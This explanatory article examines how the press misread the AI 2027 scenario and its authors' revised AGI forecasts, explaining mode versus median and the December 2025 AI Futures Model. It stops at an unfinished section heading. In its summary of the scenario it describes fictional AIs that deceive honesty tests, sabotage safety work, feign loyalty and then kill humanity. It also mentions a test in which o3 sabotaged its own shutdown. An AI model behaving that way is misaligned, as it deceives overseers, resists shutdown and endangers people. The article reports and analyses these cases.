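# January 2026 press coverage of the AI 2027 revision as a delayed doomsday

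## What AI 2027 said, and what its authors forecast in April 2025

AI 2027 is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 to about 2030, told mostly month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it online on 3 April 2025. They wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving the AI company OpenAI in 2024. In the story, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and in one of two endings it kills humanity in 2030.

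At the end of December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, and in January 2026 the Guardian and then other outlets reported that the end of the world had moved back. Some wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted human extinction in 2027. To judge those reports, a reader needs to know what happens in AI 2027 and when, and also which dates its authors expected when they published it, because those differed from the dates in the story.

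### The scenario and its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that sets out to build AI that is good at AI research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues described the first few months, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over.

The first two years are fairly tame. AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) are clumsy in mid-2025. By early 2026 an internal model called Agent-1 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could without AI. Late in 2026 a cheap version of Agent-1 throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil. In January 2027 Agent-1's successor, Agent-2, triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in February Chinese spies steal the new model.

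In March 2027, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which AI 2027 calls a superhuman coder because it can do the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies at once, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only about four times as fast as it would be without AI, because coding is just one of the things that limit research. In April, the company's safety team tries to align Agent-3, or give it the goals the company intends, but has no way to check whether it has succeeded. Agent-3 gets better at passing honesty tests, which could mean that it has become either more honest or better at lying. Nobody dies in either month, and few people outside the company know that Agent-3 exists. In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) and releases a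 smaller version of Agent-3 to the public.

From there the authors take AI through three more milestones before the end of the year.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the intellectual work of AI research | August 2027 |
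| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The authors estimated these gaps by working out how long each step would take if only humans worked on it, then shortening that time to account for help from the AI available by then. Each better AI speeds up development of the next. By September in the scenario, 300,000 copies of a new system, Agent-4, make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

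Agent-4 has goals of its own, and OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work. In October 2027 someone leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. A joint committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind, and the story splits at this decision.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the company, the government and then the military. The narrator says humans have their last plausible chance to keep control in December 2027. The years that follow look like a golden age. Robots build factories, a treaty averts war between America and China, and diseases and poverty recede through 2028 and 2029. But the treaty puts both countries under a single AI that serves neither.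 In mid-2030 that AI, short of room to expand, spreads biological weapons through major cities and sets them off with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

In the race ending, humans lose control at about the end of 2027 and die two and a half years later. Giving 2027 as the scenario's date for extinction confuses these two events. On the August 2026 AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the AIs in the story are in no hurry, so they wait until they can almost certainly survive without people.

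In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets the copies of Agent-4 coordinate, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds a series of models that "think" in readable English, so that humans can spot plotting. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, this time loyal to the people running it. Humanity survives and starts to settle the solar system around 2030, but a small circle of officials and executives controls the AIs.

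The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then asked what would have to change for humans to stay in charge. Lifland told AXRP that they struggled to write a good ending that did not depend on luck. He also said they wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make people think they were more confident than they were.

They had grounds for that worry, since a detailed story is bound to be wrong in most of its details. Lifland gave the AIs' goals as an example. The authors had to pick one specific set, and he recalled giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. For the killing in mid-2030 to happen, AI would have to advance on the story's schedule, turn out misaligned, escape detection for long enough and prefer humans dead. The chance of that catastrophe on that date was therefore a good deal smaller than whatever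 chance an author gave to AGI in 2027.

### Mode and median

A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen spreads probability over many years. Two common ways to summarize that spread as one date are the mode, which is the most likely year, and the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two can differ, and much of the confusion in January 2026 came from that difference.

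In an invented forecast, AGI has a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 25% in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 45% later or never, with less than 15% in any single year after 2028. The mode is 2027, the most likely year. The cumulative probability is 40% by the end of 2027 and 55% by the end of 2028. It reaches 50% two-thirds of the way through 2028, so the median is around the end of August 2028.

This forecaster can truthfully say both that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI and that AGI will probably not have arrived by the end of 2027, since the chance that it will not is 60%. AI forecasts are often lopsided like this, because an early arrival has only a few years in which to happen, while a late one could happen at any point over decades. The long tail of late possibilities makes the median later without changing the mode.

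The forecast's mode was 2027 and its median was 2028. Someone comparing forecasts over time could mistake the difference between these two figures for a one-year delay, even though nobody had changed their mind.

### What the authors expected in April 2025

Kokotajlo's real forecast was similar to the invented one. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a dated history of his medians for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median was 2027 from December 2022 through January 2025. In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published, he announced that it had moved to 2028. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo, its lead author, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at only about 40%.

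AI 2027 is named for that year mostly because the authors began the first draft in January 2024, when 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. Lifland said on AXRP that shifting the whole story by a year or two after the median changed would have been a lot of work. The year 2027 also remained Kokotajlo's mode, and Lifland said everyone on the team considered it one of the most likely years, or close to it.

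When the scenario came out, Alexander explained all this to readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a post titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the runaway phase in which AI improves AI, had shifted from 2027 to 2028 while they worked on the scenario. The rest of the team, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning he thought there was roughly a one-in-five chance of things going that fast or faster. That is well below Kokotajlo's 40%. The two numbers measure slightly different things, since Alexander was speaking for a group and about the pace of the whole story, but the gap also reflects real disagreement within the team.

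Lifland's forecasts were among the later ones. His median for a superhuman coder was 2030, and he added a year to reach AGI in 2031. Early versions of his quantitative model of when AI would automate coding gave earlier dates than he expected, which moved his AGI median from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 that December. Kokotajlo named an argument from the same work as the main reason his own median had moved later. The gap between their medians had narrowed from eight years to three by publication.

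| Forecast as of April 2025 | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| Published model, two variants | Superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028 |

The last row is the model the authors published alongside the scenario, in two variants called "time horizon extension" and "benchmarks and gaps". It drew on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of coding task it can handle, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. According to METR, the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The modellers projected this trend, guessed how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, and allowed for the gap between METR's tidy test tasks and real work.

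The forecast depends heavily on whether the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace or doubles faster and faster. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the time horizon would become infinite at that point, which never happens with steady doublings. Lifland thinks the trend will speed up in the long run, because an AI that beats the best humans at tasks of every length has, in effect, an unlimited horizon. But he knew of little empirical support for this at the time, and other people disagreed with him. The April 2025 model therefore included a 45% chance of a speeding-up trend, 45% of a steady one and 10% of a slowing one. He has since said that the method's two biggest limitations are the shape of that curve and the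 wide disagreement about how capable an AI has to be before it can replace programmers.

The variants of Lifland's model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he forecast 2030. That was reasonable given how uncertain the model's inputs were. According to the AI Futures Project, he gave some weight to the possibility that the model was flawed or left things out, and some to other ways of estimating the date, most of which gave later dates.

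The dates in the table are all for AI capabilities, not human extinction. The authors reasoned that if a superhuman coder took longer to arrive, AI progress was harder than they had assumed, so the later steps would not only start later but also take longer.

### How prominently the authors stated their uncertainty

The authors often wrote about their uncertainty, but mostly in places where a hurried reader would not look. A blog reposted the foreword on 3 May 2025, preserving the wording of the time (*The AI 2027 Report*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Near the top, the foreword introduces the scenario as the authors' "best guess" about what the coming of superhuman AI might look like. A few lines later it calls the scenario "one of many possible futures". Further down, the authors write that they have set themselves "an impossible task", which they compare to predicting the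 course of a third world war in 2027. They also state that their goal is predictive accuracy, so a reader had good reason to take the dates seriously.

The main text of the foreword does not mention a mode or a median. The words "best guess" carry a mark for the work's first footnote, which readers had to click on to learn that 2027 was no longer Kokotajlo's median. The PDF edition has no such note in its preface, and its footnote 1 is about whether people will let an AI agent do their shopping. The PDF's preface does admit that "much of this is guesswork".

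The story's supplementary notes contain more caveats. In one, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that their forecast through 2026 is much better grounded than what follows, because from 2027 on AI starts to speed up its own development and they can no longer rely on trend lines. They thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. In another note, they write that all the forecasters placed 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder, which describes the modes of their forecasts, though they don't use that word. In the October 2027 chapter, they compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player and add that they are "not particularly attached" to this version of events.

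In one of these notes, the authors call the course of AI progress over 2027, from roughly matching a research engineer to surpassing all humans at everything, "roughly our median guess". In context, this seems to refer to how fast AI would improve once it could roughly match a research engineer. Even a careful reader could mistake it for a median forecast of 2027 for superhuman AI, which not even Kokotajlo held by April 2025.

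The story, which is the part most people read, has month and year headings without probabilities. Until Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword in November 2025, someone who read from the title to either ending without opening a footnote would have found nothing to suggest that the authors' medians were later than 2027.

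## How 2027 came to be read as a date for doomsday

Journalists and critics had tied 2027 to the end of the world well before January 2026. In the spring and summer of 2025, interviewers and headline writers paired the year with the worse of the two endings in AI 2027. In November, Kokotajlo wrote on X that he now expected AGI around 2030, and one of his best-known critics announced that doomsday had moved.

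### The first headlines

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, by the group's own count. Lifland told AXRP that the group saw scenarios as a good way to reach a wide audience, because a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument and people are more likely to finish it. But people who never opened the website relied on someone else's summary, often a sentence or two long.

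On 15 May 2025 the New York Times published columnist Ross Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Douthat (2025) told his audience that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us", bringing either a strange utopia or a threat to kill everyone. He then welcomed his guest as "herald of the apocalypse". This is a defensible summary of the scenario, since in the race ending superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the threat begins then. But a listener could still conclude that the killing was also expected in 2027.

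Early in the conversation, Kokotajlo cautioned that the scenario was a best guess and that things could go faster or slower. He said he now thought 2028 more likely than 2027, and called this good news. Douthat replied, "That's an extra year of human civilization, which is very exciting." Kokotajlo said "That's right" and went on to describe the scenario.

The joke's arithmetic was sound, because if AGI comes a year later, whatever follows from it should come at least a year later too. But the joke also treated the arrival of AGI as the moment civilization ends, and Kokotajlo did not correct this. When they discussed the race ending, he explained, without giving a year, that the AIs would wait until they had enough hard power to stop pretending, and would then kill all the humans.

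Douthat himself had a reason to distinguish the date of superintelligence from the date of extinction. He doubted the story's speed more than its direction, and he bet that it would take five to ten years to go from a superintelligence's design for a robot plumber to large numbers of factories building them. Kokotajlo called that reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster. The disagreement affects the date of extinction because the AIs in the race ending wait to kill people until they can survive without them. On Douthat's estimate, they would wait until well into the 2030s even if superintelligence arrived on schedule.

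The British magazine The Week went further in its headline, *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* The article can be dated to about June 2025 because it refers to a test "last month" in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown, and news of that test came out in late May. Under the headline, The Week told readers that AI 2027 predicted superintelligence could emerge by 2027 and might then pursue goals at odds with human interests. That summary does not mention extinction.

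Most of the article is about whether to worry at all. The Week took its description of the forecast, "scary and vivid", from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that the AI industry oversells its progress, and reported his view that humanity almost certainly has many years to prepare, if not decades. It also cited the journalist Steven Levy in saying that fears of an "AI apocalypse" may be overblown. The headline linked 2027 to an apocalypse, and people had to read the whole article to learn that it was the year in question for superintelligence.

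80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast on AI risk, introduced AI 2027 to its listeners as a description of how the world might get to AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030. This summary uses no more words than The Week's headline and standfirst, but it gives each event its own date and gets the dates right. Apart from the word "might", it leaves out the authors' doubts about 2027.

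### Kokotajlo's post and the "postponement"

In November 2025, a chart circulated on X that compared new AI results on coding tasks with the trend in AI 2027. Kokotajlo agreed that progress was slower than in the scenario. "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published," he wrote, and they had since become a little longer. He now put AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

Very little in Kokotajlo's November post was new. His median had been 2028 when AI 2027 was published, and he had told Douthat so in May. By late August he had moved it to about the end of 2029 after a conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, according to an X post preserved in the footnotes of a copy of the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. The November estimate of "around 2030" was later by a year at most, and possibly by a few weeks. It got far more attention than the August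 update because people compared it with the year in the scenario's title, three years earlier, and not with his previous forecast.

Marcus presented the revision as breaking news in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, summing up the scenario as a story in which AGI arrives in 2027 and "in short order kills us all". On a historical timescale, "in short order" might describe the two and a half years between the loss of control and the killing, but a reader who knows only the scenario's title would take it to mean 2027 or soon after.

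Marcus also quoted his own earlier criticism of AI 2027 to show that the problems had been visible from the start. The quotation begins with "AI doomsday in 2027" in square brackets, so he added that gloss when he quoted himself. He had granted that such a future was conceivable, but thought it far more likely that events would go differently. The authors would have agreed, because they knew how unlikely such a detailed story was. Marcus also had a more substantial complaint, that the reasoning behind the forecast was thin, but a change in Kokotajlo's median does not settle whether he was right about that.

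Marcus then concluded from the new date that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. This is roughly fair, although a median of about 2030 puts the odds near even. He also concluded that AGI is not coming during President Trump's second term "and never was", which doesn't follow. The term ends in January 2029, and someone whose median is the end of 2030 could easily put a quarter or a third of the probability before then. Marcus may have had other grounds for being so sure, but Kokotajlo's forecast doesn't support that certainty.

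A better criticism would have been that Kokotajlo's forecast kept slipping later. His median had moved from 2027 to 2028 in February, to about the end of 2029 by August, and to around 2030 in November. A forecast that slips later every few months deserves less trust than one that moves both ways, because a forecaster who can see the pattern should already have allowed for it. This criticism doesn't rely on treating the forecast as a doomsday prediction or confusing the mode with the median. It does rely on the earlier dates, which the talk of a single official postponement left out.

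The trade press covered the story in milder terms. Marketing AI Institute's *Moving Back the Timeline for AGI. Here's Why* told business readers that the authors had updated a report that "originally predicted" AGI could arrive in two years, and that their "new consensus" was about 2030. It also reported that Lifland had confirmed the median had moved back roughly three years. But the authors had no consensus, since Lifland's own median had already been 2031 in April. The three-year shift is also measured from 2027, whereas Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to about 2030 since publication. This is an easy mistake to make when a forecast's mode and median differ. The article otherwise discussed AGI and mentioned doomsday only in its account of what Marcus thought.

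### Krishnan's complaint

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, also saw Kokotajlo's post. According to Marcus, Krishnan was angry that he had been "sold a bill of goods", though the phrase is Marcus's. The grievance was that people in government had taken a document called AI 2027 seriously, and its lead author now gave a different year.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) reported in *AI 144: Thanks for the Models*, part of his weekly round-up of AI news, that Krishnan also wanted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to invite Kokotajlo and Alexander back to discuss what had changed. Mowshowitz agreed. Kokotajlo and Alexander had launched the scenario on Patel's podcast in April. Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten at the time that he had gone on it hoping his celebrity would make people pay attention to Kokotajlo. Anyone in Washington who heard that episode and then stopped following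 the subject had missed two changes of date.

Marcus claimed that the United States had built much of its economy, and its "entire national policy" on AI, around the idea that AGI was imminent. His evidence was that Vice President Vance had mentioned the scenario, that the New York Times had praised it, and that, as far as he could tell, the White House took its cues from a handful of technology podcasts. He added that those podcasts had refused to let him reply, and that many of the essay's talking points had caught on in Washington.

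This shows that officials knew of AI 2027, but not that any policy depended on the year. Krishnan is a poor example for the claim, since Mowshowitz attributes to him the same view as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that AGI is about ten years away. An adviser who holds that view is not planning around 2027, whatever he may have thought in April. Kokotajlo had also told Douthat that the scenario was a forecast, not a recommendation, and that it would be quite bad for humanity if it came true. If officials did take the race with China from the scenario and ignore its warning, they could have done so whichever year they believed in.

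Mowshowitz also objected to how people used the new date. He would accept "AGI is not imminent" as a summary of the ten-year view, but not of a median of 2030, which still leaves a government very little time to prepare for events on the scale of those in AI 2027.

### The argument over the title

Critics argued that AI 2027 had promoted the year in its title to policymakers, and that its lead author no longer believed in that date, if he ever had. Some asked for a new title, and others asked for a retraction.

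Kokotajlo answered in a thread on X. He said that when the group began writing, 2027 was his median estimate for AGI, and the other authors expected it later. By the time they finished, 2027 was his mode, the single year he thought most likely. He said they wanted to show concretely what early AGI would look like. Mowshowitz defended him, arguing that people should hear about something this important if there is a large chance of it happening in 2027. He estimated that the group as a whole put that chance at roughly 30% at publication.

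Mowshowitz argued that every way of meeting the demand for a new title would create a worse problem than it solved. Changing only the year in the title would leave it mismatched with the story. Redating the events each time the authors changed their minds would be even more confusing, and readers would lose the fixed text against which to judge the forecast later. He found the idea of retracting a hypothetical scenario absurd. That last objection seems sound, because a retraction withdraws a claim of fact, and the authors had claimed only that AGI might arrive in 2027 and that no other year was more likely.

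Few people read a title as a mode, which weakens this defence. Readers had told Kokotajlo so earlier in 2025, when the change was still only from 2027 to 2028. In an online discussion, one urged him to rename the scenario "If AI was 2027" or something similar, arguing that most people remember the title and that, when they finally noticed the authors had changed their minds, it would look like fudging the prediction to fit events. Kokotajlo replied that the group was worried about this too. He disliked the idea of renaming the scenario to draw attention to something they had been saying since the beginning, but conceded that they might have to. He also had in mind a second scenario, "AI 2032", built around Lifland's median, so that no single year would stand for the whole group.

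Daniel Kokotajlo's later account of how the group chose the name AI 2027 shows that they included the year deliberately. In a survey the group held, his first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after "What 2026 Looks Like", the 2021 blog post that had made his reputation as a forecaster. His second was "Crunchtime 2027". Discussions with colleagues had persuaded him that the title should be short and contain "27". In hindsight, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better, and even that had a proposed web address with the year in it, superintelligence2027.com.

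Dropping the year from the title would have had drawbacks. One reader said the alternatives would have attracted less attention. Another pointed out that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been misleading, because the scenario is mostly about the trends leading up to superintelligence and has only a few paragraphs on what it is like. A third argued that a later year would hardly have helped either, because if AI still looks like an ordinary technology at the end of 2027, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have saved the authors' reputation, and if it doesn't, nobody will hold the title against them.

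The title "AI 2027" reads like a prediction for that year, and it is a large part of why people wrongly thought the authors expected AGI in 2027. The authors put their most likely year on the cover and gave their medians only in a footnote and a supplement.

The title is much less to blame for the belief that AI 2027 predicted everyone would die in 2027, since the words "AI 2027" don't suggest death. That belief comes from attaching the killing at the end of the story to the year in the title. Douthat's joke, The Week's headline and Marcus's "in short order" all encouraged people to make that connection. The title made it easier because 2027 was the only date from the story that most people knew.

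### The note of 22 November

On 22 November 2025, the authors added a note to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year at publication, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". That phrase links to an explanation of lopsided probability distributions, and a second link leads to the group's latest forecasts.

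Until then the foreword had addressed this only in its first footnote. In a discussion under *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the scenario's authors quoted that footnote in the group's defence. In it, the authors wrote that they disagreed among themselves, that their median was somewhat later than the story, and that the story showed "something like our mode". But the same author conceded that the footnote probably did not give Kokotajlo's median of 2028. It referred readers to the timelines forecast, which gave the medians of Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic because they had written it. A careful reader could therefore check both the footnote and the forecast and still not find the lead author's median.

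The note was a clear improvement because it put the point in the main text, where readers can see it without clicking. The only year it mentions is 2027. Mowshowitz thought a prominent note was the right response and a fair request from critics, but he wanted the authors to go further and print the actual numbers, both the mode and the median, with a running record of how they changed. He also suggested adding a box at the top of the page, alongside existing ones such as "What is this?", that readers could open to see the authors' current best prediction.

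The authors explained that 2027 was the mode, not the median, of their forecast for the arrival of AGI. This addressed only one of the two confusions, because they did not add that the deaths in AI 2027's race ending come in 2030, or that its other ending has no extinction.

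## The December 2025 model and where the year 2034 came from

On 31 December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland, with Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner, announced a new forecasting model on the AI Futures Project blog. The January reports were about this announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and the accompanying interactive website. The four had rebuilt the calculation behind the forecast dates, not written a new scenario. The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April 2025 models had.

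### How the model works

The model takes estimates of how fast a leading AI company's computing power and staff will grow, how quickly AI is getting better at coding, and how much it already helps researchers. It produces dates for a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder (AC), which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The later milestones are AI that can replace every human AI researcher, AGI, and superintelligence. Each run gives one date per milestone, so AI Futures Project shows its uncertainty by running the model many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from the ranges it finds plausible.

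The date for the Automated Coder depends on METR's time horizon trend. The December 2025 model extends that trend, assumes how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and calculates from that how much "effective compute" it would take to train one. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a better training method counts the same as buying more chips. As effective compute rises, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks, until it can do all of them.

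Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, set out the rest of the mechanism in a comment under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a copy of the announcement on a forum. Coding work and computing power together determine how many experiments a company can run. Multiplying that by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, gives the company's research effort, R. Software efficiency, S, then grows according to this equation:

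dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R / S^β, where β measures how much harder progress gets as the software improves. If β were 0.5, the company would need twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate once its software was four times as efficient. But better software also makes AI more capable, which adds to research effort. Progress speeds up if research effort grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if it grows more slowly.

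The authors admit that only some of the inputs rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses. One of the guesses is the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, meaning the length of task it must complete 80% of the time. Lifland's figure was about 125 years of human work and Kokotajlo's was three years. Getting from three years to 125 takes between five and six doublings. That adds about two and a half years at the pace both men assumed at the time, 5.5 months per doubling, or less if the doublings speed up. Kwa thought even three years was far more than AI would need before coding stopped holding research back. He also doubted that a three-year horizon has a clear meaning, since it doesn't specify how much feedback the AI gets from a manager along the way.

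Another reader of the forum copy objected to how the authors used Lifland's point that the time horizon must eventually become unlimited. The reader argued that this is a fact about the measure and doesn't mean the abilities needed to automate research will arrive any sooner. The authors replied that an AI with a very long time horizon is direct evidence of an Automated Coder, whatever the shape of the curve. That is reasonable if the tasks resemble real work, but much still depends on a guess about the curve.

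The guess matters a great deal. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa counted 33 parameters in the group's model. He found that one of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. He then built a model with eight parameters and no time horizon. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development was in 2032, and he concluded that the group's results were fairly robust to simplification. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it is not an independent check, because Kwa spent only about 15 hours on his version and took some of his inputs from other forecasters' models.

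### Why coding automation moved later

To explain the change, the authors compared when the old and new models predicted the April milestone, the superhuman coder, with each of Lifland's inputs set to its median. The simpler of the two April models gave January 2027 if growth in the time horizon sped up and September 2028 if it stayed steady. The new model gave December 2031, which includes a fix on 8 January that moved its dates slightly later. The new date is therefore three and a quarter to five years later. The authors broke down the five-year difference because growth in the time horizon also speeds up under the new model's median inputs.

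| Change from the April model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Two of the five years, the largest item, come from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The April model did not properly account for diminishing returns, so AI that doubled the pace of software research would double the rate of progress forever, even as the easy improvements ran out. It also overestimated the speedup from AI that was only partway to a superhuman coder. If the finished coder made research four times as fast, AI at the halfway point in the old model already made it twice as fast. The new model gives much smaller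 gains along the way. About half of the difference in these partway gains came from a bug in the old code, and the rest from an optimistic choice of method.

Lifland's median estimate at the end of 2025 was that AI was making software research 10% faster. In AI 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. A smaller boost early on leaves less progress to build on later, which delays the final date substantially.

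Most of the five-year delay comes from corrections to the authors' own calculations. They attribute only about 0.6 years of it to slower AI progress than they had expected on METR's 80% time horizon, and they wrote that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had. Their own forecasts did not move by five years, since Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had already been 2030 in April.

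Progress after coding is automated is also slower in the new model. In the April model, once AI had taken over AI research, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. With the new median inputs, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if better research taste were the only driver of progress. Growing supplies of computing power offset some of this slowdown, and the doublings do get faster in 38% of the simulations. But the typical path from automated coding to superintelligence became longer, so the forecast date for superintelligence moved back further than the date for automated coding.

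### The year 2034

Several January reports gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, for example, put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence "closer to 2034". The text of the December announcement mentions 2034 only in two other contexts. One is the date for AGI from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI. The other is a what-if calculation by Kokotajlo, who found that his date for an Automated Coder would move five years later, to 2034, if the time horizon kept doubling at a steady pace.

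The 2034 date in the press came from the model's website, which by default showed the dates from a single run with every input set to Lifland's median. A note at the top left identified the inputs as his. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all presented these dates as Kokotajlo's view. The year is consistent with other results from the model. With Lifland's median inputs, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031 and the less demanding Automated Coder a little earlier. When Kwa tried the website with similar settings, superintelligence arrived 2.7 years after the Automated Coder.

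A median-parameter run was a poor choice for the opening page, because its result can be far from the median of the simulations. Suppose a project faces two delays, one after the other, and each is equally likely to last one, two or nine years, regardless of how long the other lasts. The median of each delay is two years, so a run with both set to their medians takes four years. But there are nine equally likely combinations:

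| | Second delay: 1 year | Second delay: 2 years | Second delay: 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First delay: 1 year** | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| **First delay: 2 years** | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| **First delay: 9 years** | 10 | 11 | 18 |

In order, the totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, and the middle one is 10. Each delay will probably be short, but the chance that both will be short is only four in nine. A run that sets everything to its median includes no long delays, even though at least one will probably happen.

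Lifland's forecast also differed from the model's output. He put his median for AGI at January 2035, which he said was a year and a half earlier than the model's output with his inputs, so the model's median was about the middle of 2036. Its median for superintelligence can't be earlier than that, because superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. Yet the run on the opening page reached superintelligence in 2034, at least two years sooner. The year in the headlines was therefore neither Kokotajlo's forecast nor the median of the model's simulations with Lifland's inputs.

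The December update gave no date for human extinction, in 2034 or any other year. The model's milestones are all levels of AI ability. To get from superintelligence to extinction, a forecaster would also need to estimate what the AI wants, whether people can stop it and how long it would wait. eWeek correctly told readers that the update did not try to predict if or when AI might destroy humanity. Someone could get 2036 or 2037 by adding to 2034 the two and a half years between superintelligence and the killing in AI 2027's race ending, but that would mean assuming the race ending comes true, which the authors had not done.

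### What Kokotajlo and Lifland expected in January 2026

Each man also made an all-things-considered forecast, which was his final estimate after adjusting the model's output. These forecasts represent what each man believed when the news stories came out.

| Median in January 2026 | Automated Coder | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | January 2035 |

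Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it about a year and a half later (the December announcement has mid-2032, slightly later than the figure in the table), mainly because the model probably contained mistakes he hadn't found. He had made the same kind of adjustment in April, and by the end of the year he thought his later date looked more accurate than the model's. He also worried that AI companies might run short of good training data. For AGI he moved the date earlier, because the model leaves out how AI could help design and make chips and how it could help in the wider economy.

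He gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. His median for the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence was about two years, but his median date for AGI, which comes no later than superintelligence, was almost three years after his median date for the Automated Coder. This is possible because of the long tail in his forecast, which means that the medians can't simply be added, as with the two delays.

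Kokotajlo's intuition was that roughly the events of AI 2027 would happen, "just maybe taking a year or two longer to play out". With his own inputs, the model gave a later median, but he decided to trust the model more than his gut and kept its median. He widened the range, leaving a 9% chance of events running out of control by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. His median for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence was a year and a half. Adding that to late 2029 gives mid-2031. Medians don't add exactly, but his date for superintelligence was probably still well before 2034.

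METR's time horizon had been doubling about every four months, and Kokotajlo calculated that even steady growth at that rate would bring an Automated Coder in 2030. But he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. Since 2024, companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, and he expected that they would be unable to keep increasing it so quickly.

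A week before the first headlines about a delay, Kokotajlo also wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates, and that within one to three months he expected to revise his forecast to an earlier date. That expectation is open to the same criticism as his repeated shifts to later dates in 2025.

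## The Guardian's report of 6 January 2026 and the reports that repeated its framing

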